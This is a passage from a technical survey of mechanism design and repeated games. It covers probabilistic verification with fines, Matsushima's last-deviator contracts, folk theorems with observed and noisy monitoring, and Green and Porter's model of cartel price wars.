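*Optimal Random Taxation* (2026) relies on the same kind of extreme aversion to loss, although nobody in its model breaks a rule. A government announces a near-zero probability that next period's tax on labour will be close to 100 per cent. People who cannot bear to fall below a minimum level of consumption have to save in case this happens, so the government can sell them its debt at as high a price as it likes. The probability can be so low that the random tax itself hardly affects anyone's welfare.

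Rare punishment helps Mirrlees's employer because extremely bad results are strong evidence of slacking. Holmström points out that once the employer knows the output, she should normally not make the pay for that output depend on a lottery as well, because a risk-averse worker would accept a smaller but certain payment and have the same incentive to work. An inspector does have a reason to inspect at random, since each inspection costs money.

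### Catching lies only some of the time

A designer who can rule out large lies but not small ones may gain nothing by doing so. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012) prove in *Mechanism Design* that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds even if each voter can lie only by swapping two neighbouring candidates on the ballot. If no such swap ever benefits a voter, a series of swaps doesn't either, so any rule that withstands the small lies also withstands the large ones.

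Inspection is much more powerful when every lie has a small chance of being caught. In one model, a participant reports a type, receives the outcome intended for that type, and then gets a payment unless the designer has discovered a lie. If the designer raises everyone's payment by K, a liar loses the increase with probability ρ, so it deters any lie that gains less than ρK. If every lie has at least some fixed probability of discovery and payoffs are bounded, a large enough K makes truthful reporting optimal under any social choice function.

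This method needs no fines, but it is expensive, and the gains it can deter are limited by how much the designer can afford to pay honest people. To deter a gain of 10 when ρ is 2 per cent, the designer has to pay each participant an extra 500, or 500,000 in total for a group of 1,000. A fine of 500 would deter the same lies and cost the designer nothing.

If some lies are completely safe, ordinary payments have to deter them. When two types can safely pass for each other, payments can deter both lies only if swapping the types' outcomes would not raise their combined value. A similar condition applies to longer chains of types.

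A designer can sometimes pay less by allowing some applicants to lie. In an example that Caragiannis and colleagues adapt from earlier work, three types of applicant all value a grant at 1, and the designer wants only the second and third types to have it. The first type can pass as the second, and the second as the third, but no other lies are possible. The designer could pay the first type 1 to be honest, or she could give the grant only to people who claim to be the third type. In that case the second type gets the grant by lying, the first type can't get it, and the designer pays nothing extra. In general, finding the cheapest scheme when lies are allowed is NP-hard, which suggests that no efficient method exists, whereas the cheapest truthful payments are easy to compute.

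Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, extend the model to faulty checking devices and to participants who cannot reason about what others will do. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, whenever someone has to act, the worst result that can follow from honesty is at least as good as the best that can follow from a lie. To guarantee this for any social choice function, the expected fine has to cover the whole range B between the highest and lowest possible payoffs:

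qρF ≥ B.

Only the overall probability of catching a liar matters, so the designer can either always use a device that often fails or rarely use one that never does. A fine of B requires the designer to catch every liar, but with a fine of 100B, catching one in 100 is enough. To check only ten people on average in a group of 10,000, the designer needs a fine of 1,000B.

One of their examples is a GPS logger that checks where people live. Suppose its readings along a road are wrong by up to 50 metres in either direction, with every error equally likely. The designer fines people only if the reading is more than 50 metres from the reported address, so honest people never pay. Someone who lies by 20 metres pays 20 per cent of the time, and someone who lies by 1 metre pays 1 per cent of the time. If the gain is proportional to the size of the lie, one moderate fine deters both. But if the expected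 fine has to cover the whole range B, deterring a lie of 1 metre takes a fine of 100B.

Making honesty obviously best is even harder if the designer cannot check some people at all. Suppose a town will build a bridge only if at least half its residents value it at 1 rather than at almost nothing. A resident who values it at 1 and says so may get no bridge, because too few others agree, while one who denies it may get the bridge anyway. Honesty is therefore not obviously best until nearly everyone has answered and the result is almost settled. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that for problems like this, the share of residents whom the designer must be able to check approaches 100 per cent as the population grows. If honesty did not have to be obviously best, the town could keep the gain from lying tiny without any checks, because saying yes can only make the bridge more likely, and those who hardly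 value it gain almost nothing by exaggerating.

### Tiny inspections and tiny fines

When several people know the same fact, a designer can use competition between them to reduce both inspections and fines. Caffera, Dubra and Figueroa (2016), in *Mechanism Design when players' Preferences and information coincide*, illustrate this with a well-known puzzle about an airline that loses two travellers' identical antiques. Both travellers know the price and want as much compensation as possible. The airline pays each of them the lower of the two claims. With a small probability, it also inspects one claim, usually the higher one if they differ and a random one if they match. The inspection may well find nothing, but if it exposes a false claim, the traveller who made it pays a small fine.

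Suppose the antiques cost 100 and one traveller is honest. If the other claims more, she risks a fine and gains nothing, because the lower claim determines the payment. If she claims less, she receives less. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. If both claim 150 instead, either can claim very slightly less, which costs her almost nothing and makes the airline more likely to inspect the other traveller. Because the same incentive exists at any false claim, honesty is the only equilibrium, however small the fine and the probability of discovery.

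The result assumes that travellers can undercut by any amount. Suppose the airline inspects 1 per cent of the time, examines the higher claim in 90 per cent of those inspections, detects a lie with probability 10 per cent, and charges a fine of 5. Undercutting then reduces a traveller's expected fine by 0.002, from 0.0025 to 0.0005. If claims have to be in whole cents, undercutting costs at least 0.01, so both travellers can safely keep claiming 150. The fine would have to exceed 25 to make undercutting worthwhile. Competition has reduced the gain from sticking to the lie to one cent, but the expected penalty still has to exceed that cent.

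The airline can make its expected spending on inspections as small as it likes, but not zero. Caffera and colleagues argue that if the airline never inspected when both claims were 150, travellers who had paid 100 could both claim 150 without risk. Travellers want more money whatever the antiques cost, so without an inspection the airline cannot tell a true claim of 150 from a false one. The scheme also needs at least two people who know what the antiques cost. A single traveller would make the highest possible claim, and so would two who could enforce an agreement to lie.

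### A contract that fines the last deviator

In a long relationship, people usually observe one another's behaviour much better than a court can. Matsushima (2000), in *Small Verifiability in Long-Term Relationships*, uses this to deter deviations in any number of transactions with one small fine. The players repeat a game for T rounds and see every action. At the start, they sign a contract that sets payments to be made at the end. A court can verify what happened only with a small probability ρ, and if it can't, nobody pays anything. No player can pay more than M in total.

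The players agree to cooperate until someone deviates and then to switch permanently to a worse equilibrium of the single round. Under the contract, the last player to depart from this plan pays the others M. Matsushima proves that if ρM exceeds the most that anyone can gain in one round, following the plan is the only equilibrium, whatever the number of rounds.

The proof works backwards from the last round. A player who breaks off cooperation in that round is certain to be the last deviator, and the expected fine exceeds the gain, so everyone cooperates if nobody has deviated before. In the second-to-last round, the players know that everyone will follow the plan afterwards, so a player who deviates will again be the last deviator and will also lose the benefits of later cooperation. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the contract prevents the unravelling that otherwise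 begins in the last round of a finite prisoner's dilemma.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting never gains a player more than 2 in a round. If the court can verify the history with probability 1 per cent, a fine of just over 200 is enough to deter defection. The fine does not have to grow with the number of rounds, even though the benefit of cooperation does. Each player earns 2,000 more if both cooperate for 1,000 rounds than if both defect throughout, and 200,000 more over 100,000 rounds.

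Matsushima's choice of the last deviator rather than the first matters when the single round has more than one equilibrium, as in this example from the paper:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | −3, 2 | −3, −5 |
| D | 2, −3 | 0, 0 | −3, −5 |
| E | −3, −5 | −3, −5 | 2, −2 |

The plan is to play C and switch to D after any deviation. But both playing E is also an equilibrium of the single round, and the row player prefers it to cooperation. Suppose that the expected fine is 6 and only the first deviator pays. In a 20-round game, the row player could choose D in the first round, accept the fine, and then play E for the remaining 19 rounds. The column player's best response to E is E, so the row player would get 2 − 6 + 38 = 34 instead of 20.

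If the last player to deviate is fined, choosing E when the plan calls for D is a new offence. The row player would gain at most 5 from it and face an expected fine of 6. A player who is already the last deviator risks no further fine, but the other player does and therefore chooses D. The last deviator's best response is then also D.

### When even the largest fine is too small

This contract fails if the expected fine, ρM, is less than the gain from a single breach. Matsushima's second contract can work even then because it ends with a long closing phase. In each round of this phase, the players do each other favours small enough for the expected fine to enforce. If someone broke the agreement earlier, they do smaller favours. The deviator therefore loses a little in every closing round, and over enough rounds these losses exceed the gain from the breach.

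In Matsushima's example, each of two players chooses a contribution between 0 and 1 in every round. A contribution costs the player that amount and gives the other player twice as much. If both contribute 1, each earns 1, but either could save 1 by contributing nothing. Suppose ρ is 1 per cent and M is 10, so the expected fine is 0.1. In the closing phase, each player contributes 0.05 if nobody deviated in the main phase, 0.025 if one player deviated first, and nothing if both deviated first at the same time. Withholding a contribution in this phase saves at most 0.05, which is less than the expected fine, so the players make these small contributions.

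The first player to deviate in the main phase gains at most 1 but then earns 0.025 instead of 0.05 in every closing round, so 41 closing rounds are enough to outweigh the gain. If the relationship lasts 1,000 rounds, each player averages 0.961 per round instead of 1, and over 10,000 rounds the average is 0.996. Halving the expected fine roughly doubles the number of closing rounds needed, so an almost powerless court can still support cooperation, but only in a very long relationship.

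The fine in this contract applies only to the last person to deviate during the closing phase. If it also covered the main phase, someone who had deviated there might already owe the fine when the closing phase began, and would have no reason to make even the small contributions.

The second contract works only if the players can vary their actions by small amounts, so it fails in a prisoner's dilemma where they can only cooperate or defect. It also requires the single round to have only one equilibrium, because a tiny fine cannot move players out of a second equilibrium. Under both contracts, each stage of the game has a single equilibrium, so the players cannot forgive a breach and resume cooperation. Matsushima assumes, however, that they cannot agree to cancel the contract itself.

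## Repeated games in which every action is seen

Matsushima's players needed a court, though a weak one was enough, because they knew which round would be last. When a relationship has no known end, the players can punish a deviation themselves by changing how they play in later rounds. In the simplest case, everybody sees every action, so nobody punishes by mistake.

### The trigger condition

Suppose that an agreement gives a player v in every round. By deviating, the player can earn d in one round, but the others then switch permanently to actions that hold the player to p. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. In a discounted average, the current round has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ. Deviating therefore gives an average of (1 − δ)d + δp, which is no better than v if

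(1 − δ)(d − v) ≤ δ(v − p), or equivalently δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (d − v)/(v − p).

For a one-shot lottery with a punishing branch, the condition was q/(1 − q) ≥ ε/L. The condition for the repeated game has the same form, δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (d − v)/(v − p), where δ is the weight of the future, d − v is the gain from deviating, and v − p is the punishment loss per round. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, both differences are 2, so δ has to be at least 1/2, just as the referee had to step in at least half the time. Unlike the lottery's punishing branch, which can run even when everyone complies, punishment in the repeated game happens only after someone deviates.

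Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the dilemma with the same threshold, in which players always defect if δ is below 1/2 and many other equilibria appear at exactly 1/2. With the payoffs used here, one kind of cooperation is still possible when δ is below 1/2, in which the players take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up 1 now for an extra 4 in the next round, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/4.

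### Starting the punishment by lottery

Patient players have much more deterrence than they need. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.99, the two sides of the trigger condition are 0.02 and 1.98. The players can therefore let most deviations go unpunished. Suppose that after each deviation they hold a public lottery, start the permanent punishment with probability π, and otherwise carry on as if nothing had happened. Deviating once then gives

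(1 − δ)d + δ[πp + (1 − π)v],

which is at most v if

π ≥ (1 − δ)(d − v) / (δ(v − p)).

| δ | Smallest sufficient π in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 11.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.01% |
| 0.999 | 0.10% |

If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the players can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds after the current one, which is 99 rounds when δ is 0.99. To deter a deviation, the probability of punishment π must be at least the ratio of the gain from deviating to the loss per round of punishment, divided by this expected number of rounds. Doubling the expected number of further rounds roughly halves the necessary π.

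The same π also deters repeated defection, because a player who escapes punishment faces the same choice again. With π at 2 per cent and δ at 0.99, a player who defects in every round until she is punished averages 2.34, compared with 3 from cooperating. With π at 0.5 per cent, she would average 3.68.

A short but certain punishment could also deter defection. At δ = 0.99, one round of mutual defection lowers the deviator's discounted payoff by 1.98, just less than the gain of 2, so deterrence takes two rounds, which lower it by 3.94. With a lottery, the players can match the expected loss to the gain more closely than they can with a whole number of rounds. The result has to be public, because otherwise one player might start punishing while the other was still cooperating. The lottery also has to be outside the players' control, because once somebody has defected, both would prefer to avoid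 punishment, which lowers both payoffs from 3 to 1.

### Threats that the players would carry out

A strategy profile is subgame perfect if it is an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories in which someone has deviated. This rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. The trigger in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because once both players expect permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. James Friedman proved more generally that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than those in some equilibrium of the single-round game, by switching to that equilibrium after a deviation.

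This limits how severe the punishment can be, because a player's minimax payoff may be well below every one-shot equilibrium. The classical folk theorem uses the minimax, but it can require the punishers to hurt themselves forever. Fudenberg and Maskin study a game in which this matters:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

C is the better action whatever the other player does, so both playing C is the only one-shot equilibrium. A player who chooses D holds the other to 0, the minimax payoff, but gets −2 if the other responds with C. Suppose the players agree to follow a public lottery that selects C for both with probability 60 per cent and D for both otherwise, which gives each an average of 0.2. This is a poor agreement, but the folk theorem implies that patient players can sustain it. The agreement is also a hard test because returning to the one-shot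 equilibrium would reward a deviator. A player who chooses C when the lottery selects D gains 1.

When players discount the future, a very long punishment is not necessarily a very severe one, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out. Deviations therefore cannot always be deterred by holding the deviator to 0 for just long enough to remove the gain, and threatening the punisher with the same treatment if she refuses. With δ = 0.99, six rounds are enough for the first deviator. The punisher would have to accept −2 in each of those rounds, and would do so only under a threat of being held to 0 for 117 rounds. Whoever had to carry out that second punishment would lose about 138, and no further threat could outweigh this, because a player held to 0 forever loses only about 20. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, showed earlier that such a series of ever longer punishments works if players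 do not discount the future at all.

Their solution for two players is that both minimax each other at the same time. After any deviation, both choose D for T rounds and then return to the agreement, and any deviation during the punishment restarts it. The average payoff from the start of the punishment is

w = −(1 − δ^T) + 0.2δ^T.

The punishment must be long enough to outweigh the gain of 1, but w must also stay above 0, because otherwise a player could do better by choosing C forever. With δ = 0.9, one round of punishment meets both conditions, but two rounds lower w to −0.028. With δ = 0.99, any length from 1 to 18 rounds works.

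The random trigger also works when every action is seen. If the punishment lasts 18 rounds and δ is 0.99, the players need to start it with a probability π of only 5.1 per cent after a deviation from the agreement. If δ is 0.999, they can make the punishment last 182 rounds, and the required π falls to 0.5 per cent. A deviation during the punishment must still restart it with certainty.

### Rewarding the punishers

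With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minimaxes everyone at once, because what Anna must do to punish Ben may differ from what she must do to punish Clara. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore use one punishment for each player, followed by a reward for those who carried it out. Measure each player's payoffs from the minimax, so that the minimax is 0. The players also choose a payoff v′ for each player that is positive but lower than the agreed v. Their plan has three phases:

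- In phase A, the players follow the agreement.
- If player j deviates, phase B begins, and the others hold j to 0 for T rounds.
- In phase C, which lasts forever, j gets v′ and each of the others gets their own v′ plus a reward ρ.

If a player deviates in phase B or C, phase B restarts with that player as the target. Fudenberg and Maskin ignore simultaneous deviations by several players, since an equilibrium only has to deter players who deviate alone.

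The length T has to satisfy

T + 1 > (highest payoff the deviator can get in one round) / v′.

If the highest payoff is 4, v is 2 and v′ is 1, then T must be at least 4. A player who deviates gets at most 4 in total over the next five rounds, while one who complies gets 10. The necessary length does not grow as δ approaches 1, although δ must be high enough for the five rounds to count almost equally.

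The target has no reason to resist, because she can get at most 0 while the others minimax her, and resisting only postpones v′. A punisher who refuses becomes the next target and loses ρ in every round of phase C. That loss totals nearly ρ/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as players become more patient, while the total a punisher gives up by punishing for T rounds stays bounded. If refusing would spare a punisher a loss of 40 in total and ρ is 0.1, δ must exceed about 0.9975. Since the plan for punishing each player is always the same, the players never need the ever-longer threats that failed before.

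The reward is possible only if the players can raise the punishers' payoffs without raising the deviator's. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this by assuming that the set of feasible payoffs above the minimax has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, these payoffs must fill a solid region rather than a surface or a line.

Without this condition the theorem can fail. In one of their examples, three players each choose one of two sides of a coin, and all of them earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different sides, but then they also earn 0. However the players randomize, at least two of them each choose the same side with probability 1/2 or more, so the remaining player can match both with probability at least 1/4. If a is the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, this player can get at least (1 −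 δ)/4 + δa by deviating. That cannot exceed a, so a is at least 1/4. However patient the players are, they cannot credibly threaten anyone with an average payoff below 1/4, even though the minimax payoff is 0.

### When the punisher has to randomise

In many games, opponents can minimax a player only by choosing their actions at random, because the player could evade a predictable punishment. But a punisher may get a higher payoff from one of those actions than from the others. If the players see only the actions and not the probabilities used to choose them, she can choose that action every time without giving clear proof that she deviated.

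Fudenberg and Maskin remove the temptation by making the reward in phase C depend on the actions each punisher took. A punisher who happened to draw actions that lower her payoff gets a larger reward, just large enough to make her indifferent. With two players, they instead give a punisher who takes such an action a small chance that both players will stop minimaxing each other and switch to a one-shot equilibrium. If the action lowers her payoff by 1 and the switch would be worth 50 to her, a chance of 1 in 50 compensates her exactly. This is the same calculation as for deterrence, with a rare reward in place of a rare punishment.

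Such compensation requires the players to know δ precisely. Suppose an action lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 in this round and raises it by 1/0.99 in the next. She is indifferent if δ = 0.99, but she would never take the action if δ = 0.98 and would always take it if δ = 0.995. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ask what players can achieve with strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. They prove that such strategies can mix only actions that give the player the same payoff in the current round. This is because the difference between two actions' total payoffs is a power series in δ, and if it is zero over a range of δ, every term must be zero, including the one for the current round.

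This raises the lowest payoff the others can impose on a deviator. In an example by Cavounidis and colleagues, player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 1/2 by choosing L or R with equal probability, but R always gives player 2 a higher payoff than L, so player 2 is unwilling to mix them. Player 2 can be indifferent between L and M, and mixing those two holds player 1 to 3/4. No single action holds player 1 below 1. The folk theorem still holds with 3/4 in place of 1/2, provided the payoffs above the new bound satisfy the dimension condition. But if an agreement gives player 1 a payoff of 1, punishment can now take away only 1/4 per round instead of 1/2, so the smallest sufficient π doubles.

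Triggers that return to a one-shot equilibrium do not have this problem. The π needed to deter defection falls as δ rises, so players who know only that δ is at least 0.9 can use the 11.1 per cent from the table.

### When the players know the last round

If the players know when the game will end, the trigger strategy unravels backward from the last round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the players can avoid this, even without a contract or a court, if each believes there is a small probability that the other is committed to cooperating until someone defects and to defecting from then on.

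Suppose this probability is 1 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, that payoffs are simply added up, and that ν rounds remain, including the current one. A player who defects now gets at most 5 + (ν − 1). A player who keeps to the trigger strategy gets 3ν if the other is committed, and otherwise at least ν − 1, since at worst the other defects immediately. Keeping to it is better if

0.01 × 3ν + 0.99(ν − 1) ≥ ν + 4,

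which holds when at least 250 rounds remain. In a game of 10,000 rounds, both players therefore cooperate for more than 9,700 rounds, even if neither of them is in fact committed. If the probability of commitment is halved, the number of rounds needed at the end roughly doubles.

This result's weakness is that it depends on what kind of commitment the players suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that any other payoffs above the minimax can be supported in a long two-player game if the players suspect a suitable commitment with equally small probability. A small doubt can therefore explain cooperation, but we can't use it to predict cooperation without independent evidence about what the players suspect.

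### Punishments that come late or fall short

The trigger condition assumes that the others respond in the next round and hold the deviator to exactly p. Suppose instead that the deviator can earn d in each of m rounds before they respond, and that she gets μ more than p during the punishment. If the players hold a single lottery for everything she did in those m rounds, deviating does not pay when

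(1 − δ^m)(d − v) ≤ πδ^m(v − p − μ).

In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.99, an error μ of 0.2 raises the smallest π that deters deviation from 1.01 to 1.12 per cent. A delay has a larger effect. If m is 10, π has to be 10.6 per cent, and if m is 69 or more, even certain punishment is too weak. An error matters little while v is well above p, but if v − p is no larger than μ, the punishment fails however patient the players are.

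Delays in punishment are unavoidable when each player sees the actions of only some of the others. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) considers players who see their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to those neighbours. After a deviation, the players keep to the agreement while the news spreads, then all begin the punishment at the same time. The punishment and the rewards follow Fudenberg and Maskin.

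Benso proves that the folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed, assuming again that payoffs can vary in enough dimensions. In a chain, a player in the middle could block news of a deviation or invent one. In a ring, news travels in both directions, and the players attach random numbers to their messages so that neighbours can expose a false report. This checking takes time, and in a ring of ten players the punishment starts 121 rounds after the deviation. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and the deviator earns 5 in every round until then, δ has to be at least 0.9943, compared with 0.5 without the delay. If δ is 0.9999, a random trigger needs a π of 1.2 per cent, about 120 times what it would need without the delay.

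### Finding the punishment when there are three or more players

Before players can threaten to minimax someone, they have to compute the strategies that would do it. With two players this is easy, because the punisher can treat the game as zero-sum, and zero-sum games can be solved efficiently. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) prove in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that with three players it is NP-hard even to approximate the minimax payoff closely, if the two punishers have to randomise independently.

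The proof turns a map-colouring problem into a game. The game has n points, some of them joined by lines. Two punishers each name a point and one of three colours, and the third player tries to guess a point that one of them named. The third player earns 1 for a correct guess, and also if the punishers contradict each other by giving one point two colours or two joined points the same colour. If the points can be coloured with three colours so that no joined points match, the punishers can both use that colouring, name points at random, and hold the third player to 1/n. If no such colouring exists, the third player can always earn at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). With 100 points, the third player is held to 0.01 in the first case and can earn at least 0.01003 in the second. An efficient method for telling these cases apart would therefore solve the colouring problem, and with it every problem in the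 class NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

Borgs and colleagues show that finding any equilibrium of a repeated game, even one that avoids the minimax, can be as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game with one player fewer. They take any two-player game and add a third player, the kibitzer, who picks one of the two and names an alternative action. That player then pays the kibitzer whatever the alternative would have gained, or receives the difference if it would have been worse. These payments replace the original payoffs. Each of the three can guarantee an average of 0, and their payoffs always add up to 0, so in equilibrium everybody gets exactly 0. The kibitzer can therefore never have a profitable alternative to name, so the other two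 must play an equilibrium of the original game in every round.

Finding such an equilibrium, even approximately, is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. No payoff in the kibitzer's game is strictly above the minimax, so the folk theorem does not help there. Borgs and colleagues point out that such payoffs exist if every player can hurt the others slightly without lowering their own payoff, and that this change does not make the problem essentially easier.

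Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but question its assumptions that a deviator can do unlimited computation and that players cannot remember private information from earlier rounds. If all players are efficient programs with memory, the punishers can randomise jointly by sharing the secret seed of their pseudorandom punishment. They then act as a single opponent, so a computer can find their harshest joint lottery efficiently by solving a linear programme.

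The punishers have no private channel, so they communicate through their moves. Each treats some actions as 0 and the rest as 1, and sends a public encryption key over many rounds. One of them then encrypts the seed with each of the others' keys and sends the results the same way. If the exchange takes m rounds and payoffs are measured relative to the minimax, the deviator may get the highest payoff in the game, a, in each of those rounds, plus a tiny total μ from guessing during the punishment.

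Halpern and colleagues aim for an ε-equilibrium and divide ε into three equal parts. The first covers the error from replacing the agreed lottery with a fixed sequence of moves, and the second covers the effect of discounting on that sequence. The third covers the deviator's earnings, which requires

(1 − δ)(ma + μ) ≤ ε/3.

Because μ falls below 1 in large games, it is enough for 1 − δ to be at most ε/(3(ma + 1)). Suppose there are three players with two actions each, payoffs range from −1 to 4, the exchange takes 1,000 rounds, and ε is 0.01. The game then has to last about 1.2 million rounds on average. The other two parts require about 36 million in this example.

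The result is only an ε-equilibrium because it has to cover agreements that give a player no more than the minimax, as in the kibitzer's game. There v − p is zero, so the others cannot push a player who deviates for a small gain below the agreed payoff. If the agreed payoffs exceed the minimax by a fixed amount, the same punishment can outweigh the gain once the players are patient enough.

A permanent punishment may also hurt the punishers, so Halpern and colleagues construct a second version that is approximately subgame perfect. The punishment lasts

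ℓ = n(ma + 1)/ε

rounds, where n is the largest number of actions that any player has, and then the players return to the agreement. A player who deviates every time earns at most about ma in each cycle of m + ℓ rounds, an average of less than ε/n per round. The players do not punish deviations during the punishment itself. A punisher who shirks can therefore gain up to r per round, where r is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, for m + ℓ rounds. To keep this gain small, they require 1 − δ to be at most ε/(3r(m + ℓ)). In the example, the punishment lasts about 800,000 rounds, and the game has to last 1.2 billion rounds on average.

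The players also have to choose new keys for every punishment. Once a punisher has announced a public key, some program contains the matching secret key, even if nobody can find it efficiently. Subgame perfection has to allow for a deviator who switches to that program. If the keys are new each time, the program helps the deviator in only one punishment.

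## Repeated games with noisy or occasional monitoring

When players can see every action, the threat of punishment doesn't harm compliers, because nobody deviates and nobody is punished. If players see only a noisy signal of what the others did, bad luck can look like a deviation. They can't excuse bad luck without also excusing real deviations, so to sustain cooperation they must sometimes punish when everyone has complied.

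### What false alarms cost

Suppose that an alarm goes off with probability φ if a player complies and with probability ρ if she deviates, and that every alarm leads to a punishment that reduces her payoff by L. Deterrence requires (ρ − φ)L to be at least g, her gain from deviating, as it did for Mirrlees's employer, who judged effort by output. With the smallest sufficient L, a complier loses gφ/(ρ − φ) on average. Punishing less often doesn't change this loss, because L has to rise in proportion. If the players punish after only one alarm in 100, for example, L has to be 100 times as large. The players can reduce the loss only by using an alarm that better separates deviators from compliers.

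In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that the players can't see each other's moves, only a public signal. The signal is bad with probability 10 per cent if both cooperate and 60 per cent if one defects. Then φ/(ρ − φ) is 0.2 and the gain from defecting is 2, so false alarms reduce the average payoff from 3 to 2.6. After each bad signal, a public lottery starts permanent defection with probability π. The punishment takes away 1.6 per round, and the trigger condition becomes

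π ≥ 2(1 − δ) / (δ × 0.5 × 1.6).

| δ | Smallest sufficient π | Average rounds until a false punishment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27.8% | 36 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 396 | 2.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.25% | 3,996 | 2.6 |

Greater patience makes false punishments rarer, but players also place more value on the future payoffs that each one destroys, and the two effects cancel out. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) finds the same pattern for a seller who could save 1 by lowering quality. If buyers misjudge the quality 10 per cent of the time, the seller's payoff is 0.875 instead of 1 for any discount factor δ high enough to deter cheating.

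The loss can also eliminate the benefit of cooperating. If the signal in the prisoner's dilemma were bad 30 per cent of the time when both players cooperated, false alarms would lower payoffs by 2 per round, leaving the players no better off than if they always defected.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) uses punishments of this kind to explain price wars. In the model, firms that sell the same product agree to restrict output to keep the price high. No firm sees how much the others produce, but they all see the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand.

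The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, each firm switches to its Cournot output, the quantity that maximises its own profit given what the others produce. This price war lasts T − 1 periods, after which they restrict output again. Let v be a firm's expected profit per period under the agreement, p its profit in a price war, and φ the probability that low demand alone triggers a war. The firm's average profit is then

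p + (v − p)(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + φ(δ − δ^T)).

In an example by Green and Porter, colluding firms face a probability φ of 2.5 per cent each week that a price war will start, and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms collude for 40 weeks on average between wars, so they spend a fifth of the time in price wars. If the weekly discount factor δ is 0.999, they keep 80 per cent of the extra profit from collusion.

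On these numbers, a price war costs each firm about eight weeks of that extra profit. A firm that produced enough to raise the risk of a war from 2.5 to 5 per cent for one week would lose a fifth of a week's extra profit on average. The agreement deters the firm from doing this if the additional sales bring in less than that. Since firms can also raise output by very small amounts, the marginal gain from producing more must equal the marginal increase in the expected loss. Porter showed that the best agreement gives up some profit in normal periods, because this lets the firms have fewer or shorter price wars.

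No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows this, so when the price is low they infer only that demand was weak. They still start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, every firm would have a reason to overproduce. Once a war has begun, no firm can gain by cutting its output alone.

In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars keep a cartel together. Economists had often taken such wars as a sign that a cartel was failing, and some concluded that governments had no need to intervene. Green and Porter see presumptive evidence that the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s worked as their model describes. Porter's estimates for that cartel were close to the numbers in the weekly example.

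### The best trigger

Green and Porter chose a simple trigger that is not necessarily the best one. Players do better if they punish only after the signals that most strongly indicate defection. Suppose that the bad signals in the prisoner's dilemma are of two kinds. A very bad signal appears 1 per cent of the time if both players cooperate and 20 per cent if one defects. A mildly bad signal appears 9 per cent of the time if both cooperate and 40 per cent if one defects. If the players punish only after very bad signals, φ/(ρ − φ) falls from 1/5 to 1/19, and their average payoff rises from 2.6 to about 2.9.

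The narrower trigger catches fewer deviations, so each punishment has to be harsher. Even if every very bad signal led to permanent defection, δ would have to be at least 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the broader trigger. Patient enough players don't need to punish after every bad signal, and when signals are noisy, they do better to punish only after the most incriminating ones than to decide at random whether to punish.

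*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that an optimal symmetric agreement in Green and Porter's model needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. Pearce explained why in 1992, in a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Punishing a larger set of prices more mildly generally wastes profit because of its "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior". The firms should therefore punish a small set of prices as severely as they credibly can, by switching from the best symmetric equilibrium to the worst. The punishment then continues or ends depending on whether the price falls in the second set, so a price war has no fixed length.

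The noise determines how far patience can reduce the loss. In the two-grade example, a defector is at most 20 times as likely as a cooperator to produce any given signal, so no joint punishment of this kind can bring the loss below 2/19. If the noise is normally distributed, as in Mirrlees's example, this ratio has no upper limit, and sufficiently patient players can make the loss as small as they like.

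### Shifting payoffs instead of destroying them

A price war hurts every player, but other punishments can benefit the players who aren't being punished. Suppose two partners share the profits of a business, and one partner's results look suspicious. If part of her future share goes to the other partner, a false alarm costs her money but does not reduce their combined profit.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves that such shifts in future payoffs can support any feasible payoffs above the minimax if players are patient enough. The main condition is that, for any two players, there are actions from which no deviation by one produces the same distribution of public signals as a deviation by the other. Players can then infer statistically whose payoff to reduce and whose to raise.

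The loss shrinks as players become more patient because deterring a deviation in one round then requires only a small shift in average future payoffs, roughly proportional to 1 − δ. If the players make these shifts along a smoothly curved edge of the set of possible payoffs, the loss from each shift is proportional to its square, (1 − δ)². All future rounds together have about 1/(1 − δ) times the weight of one round, so the total loss is of order 1 − δ and approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

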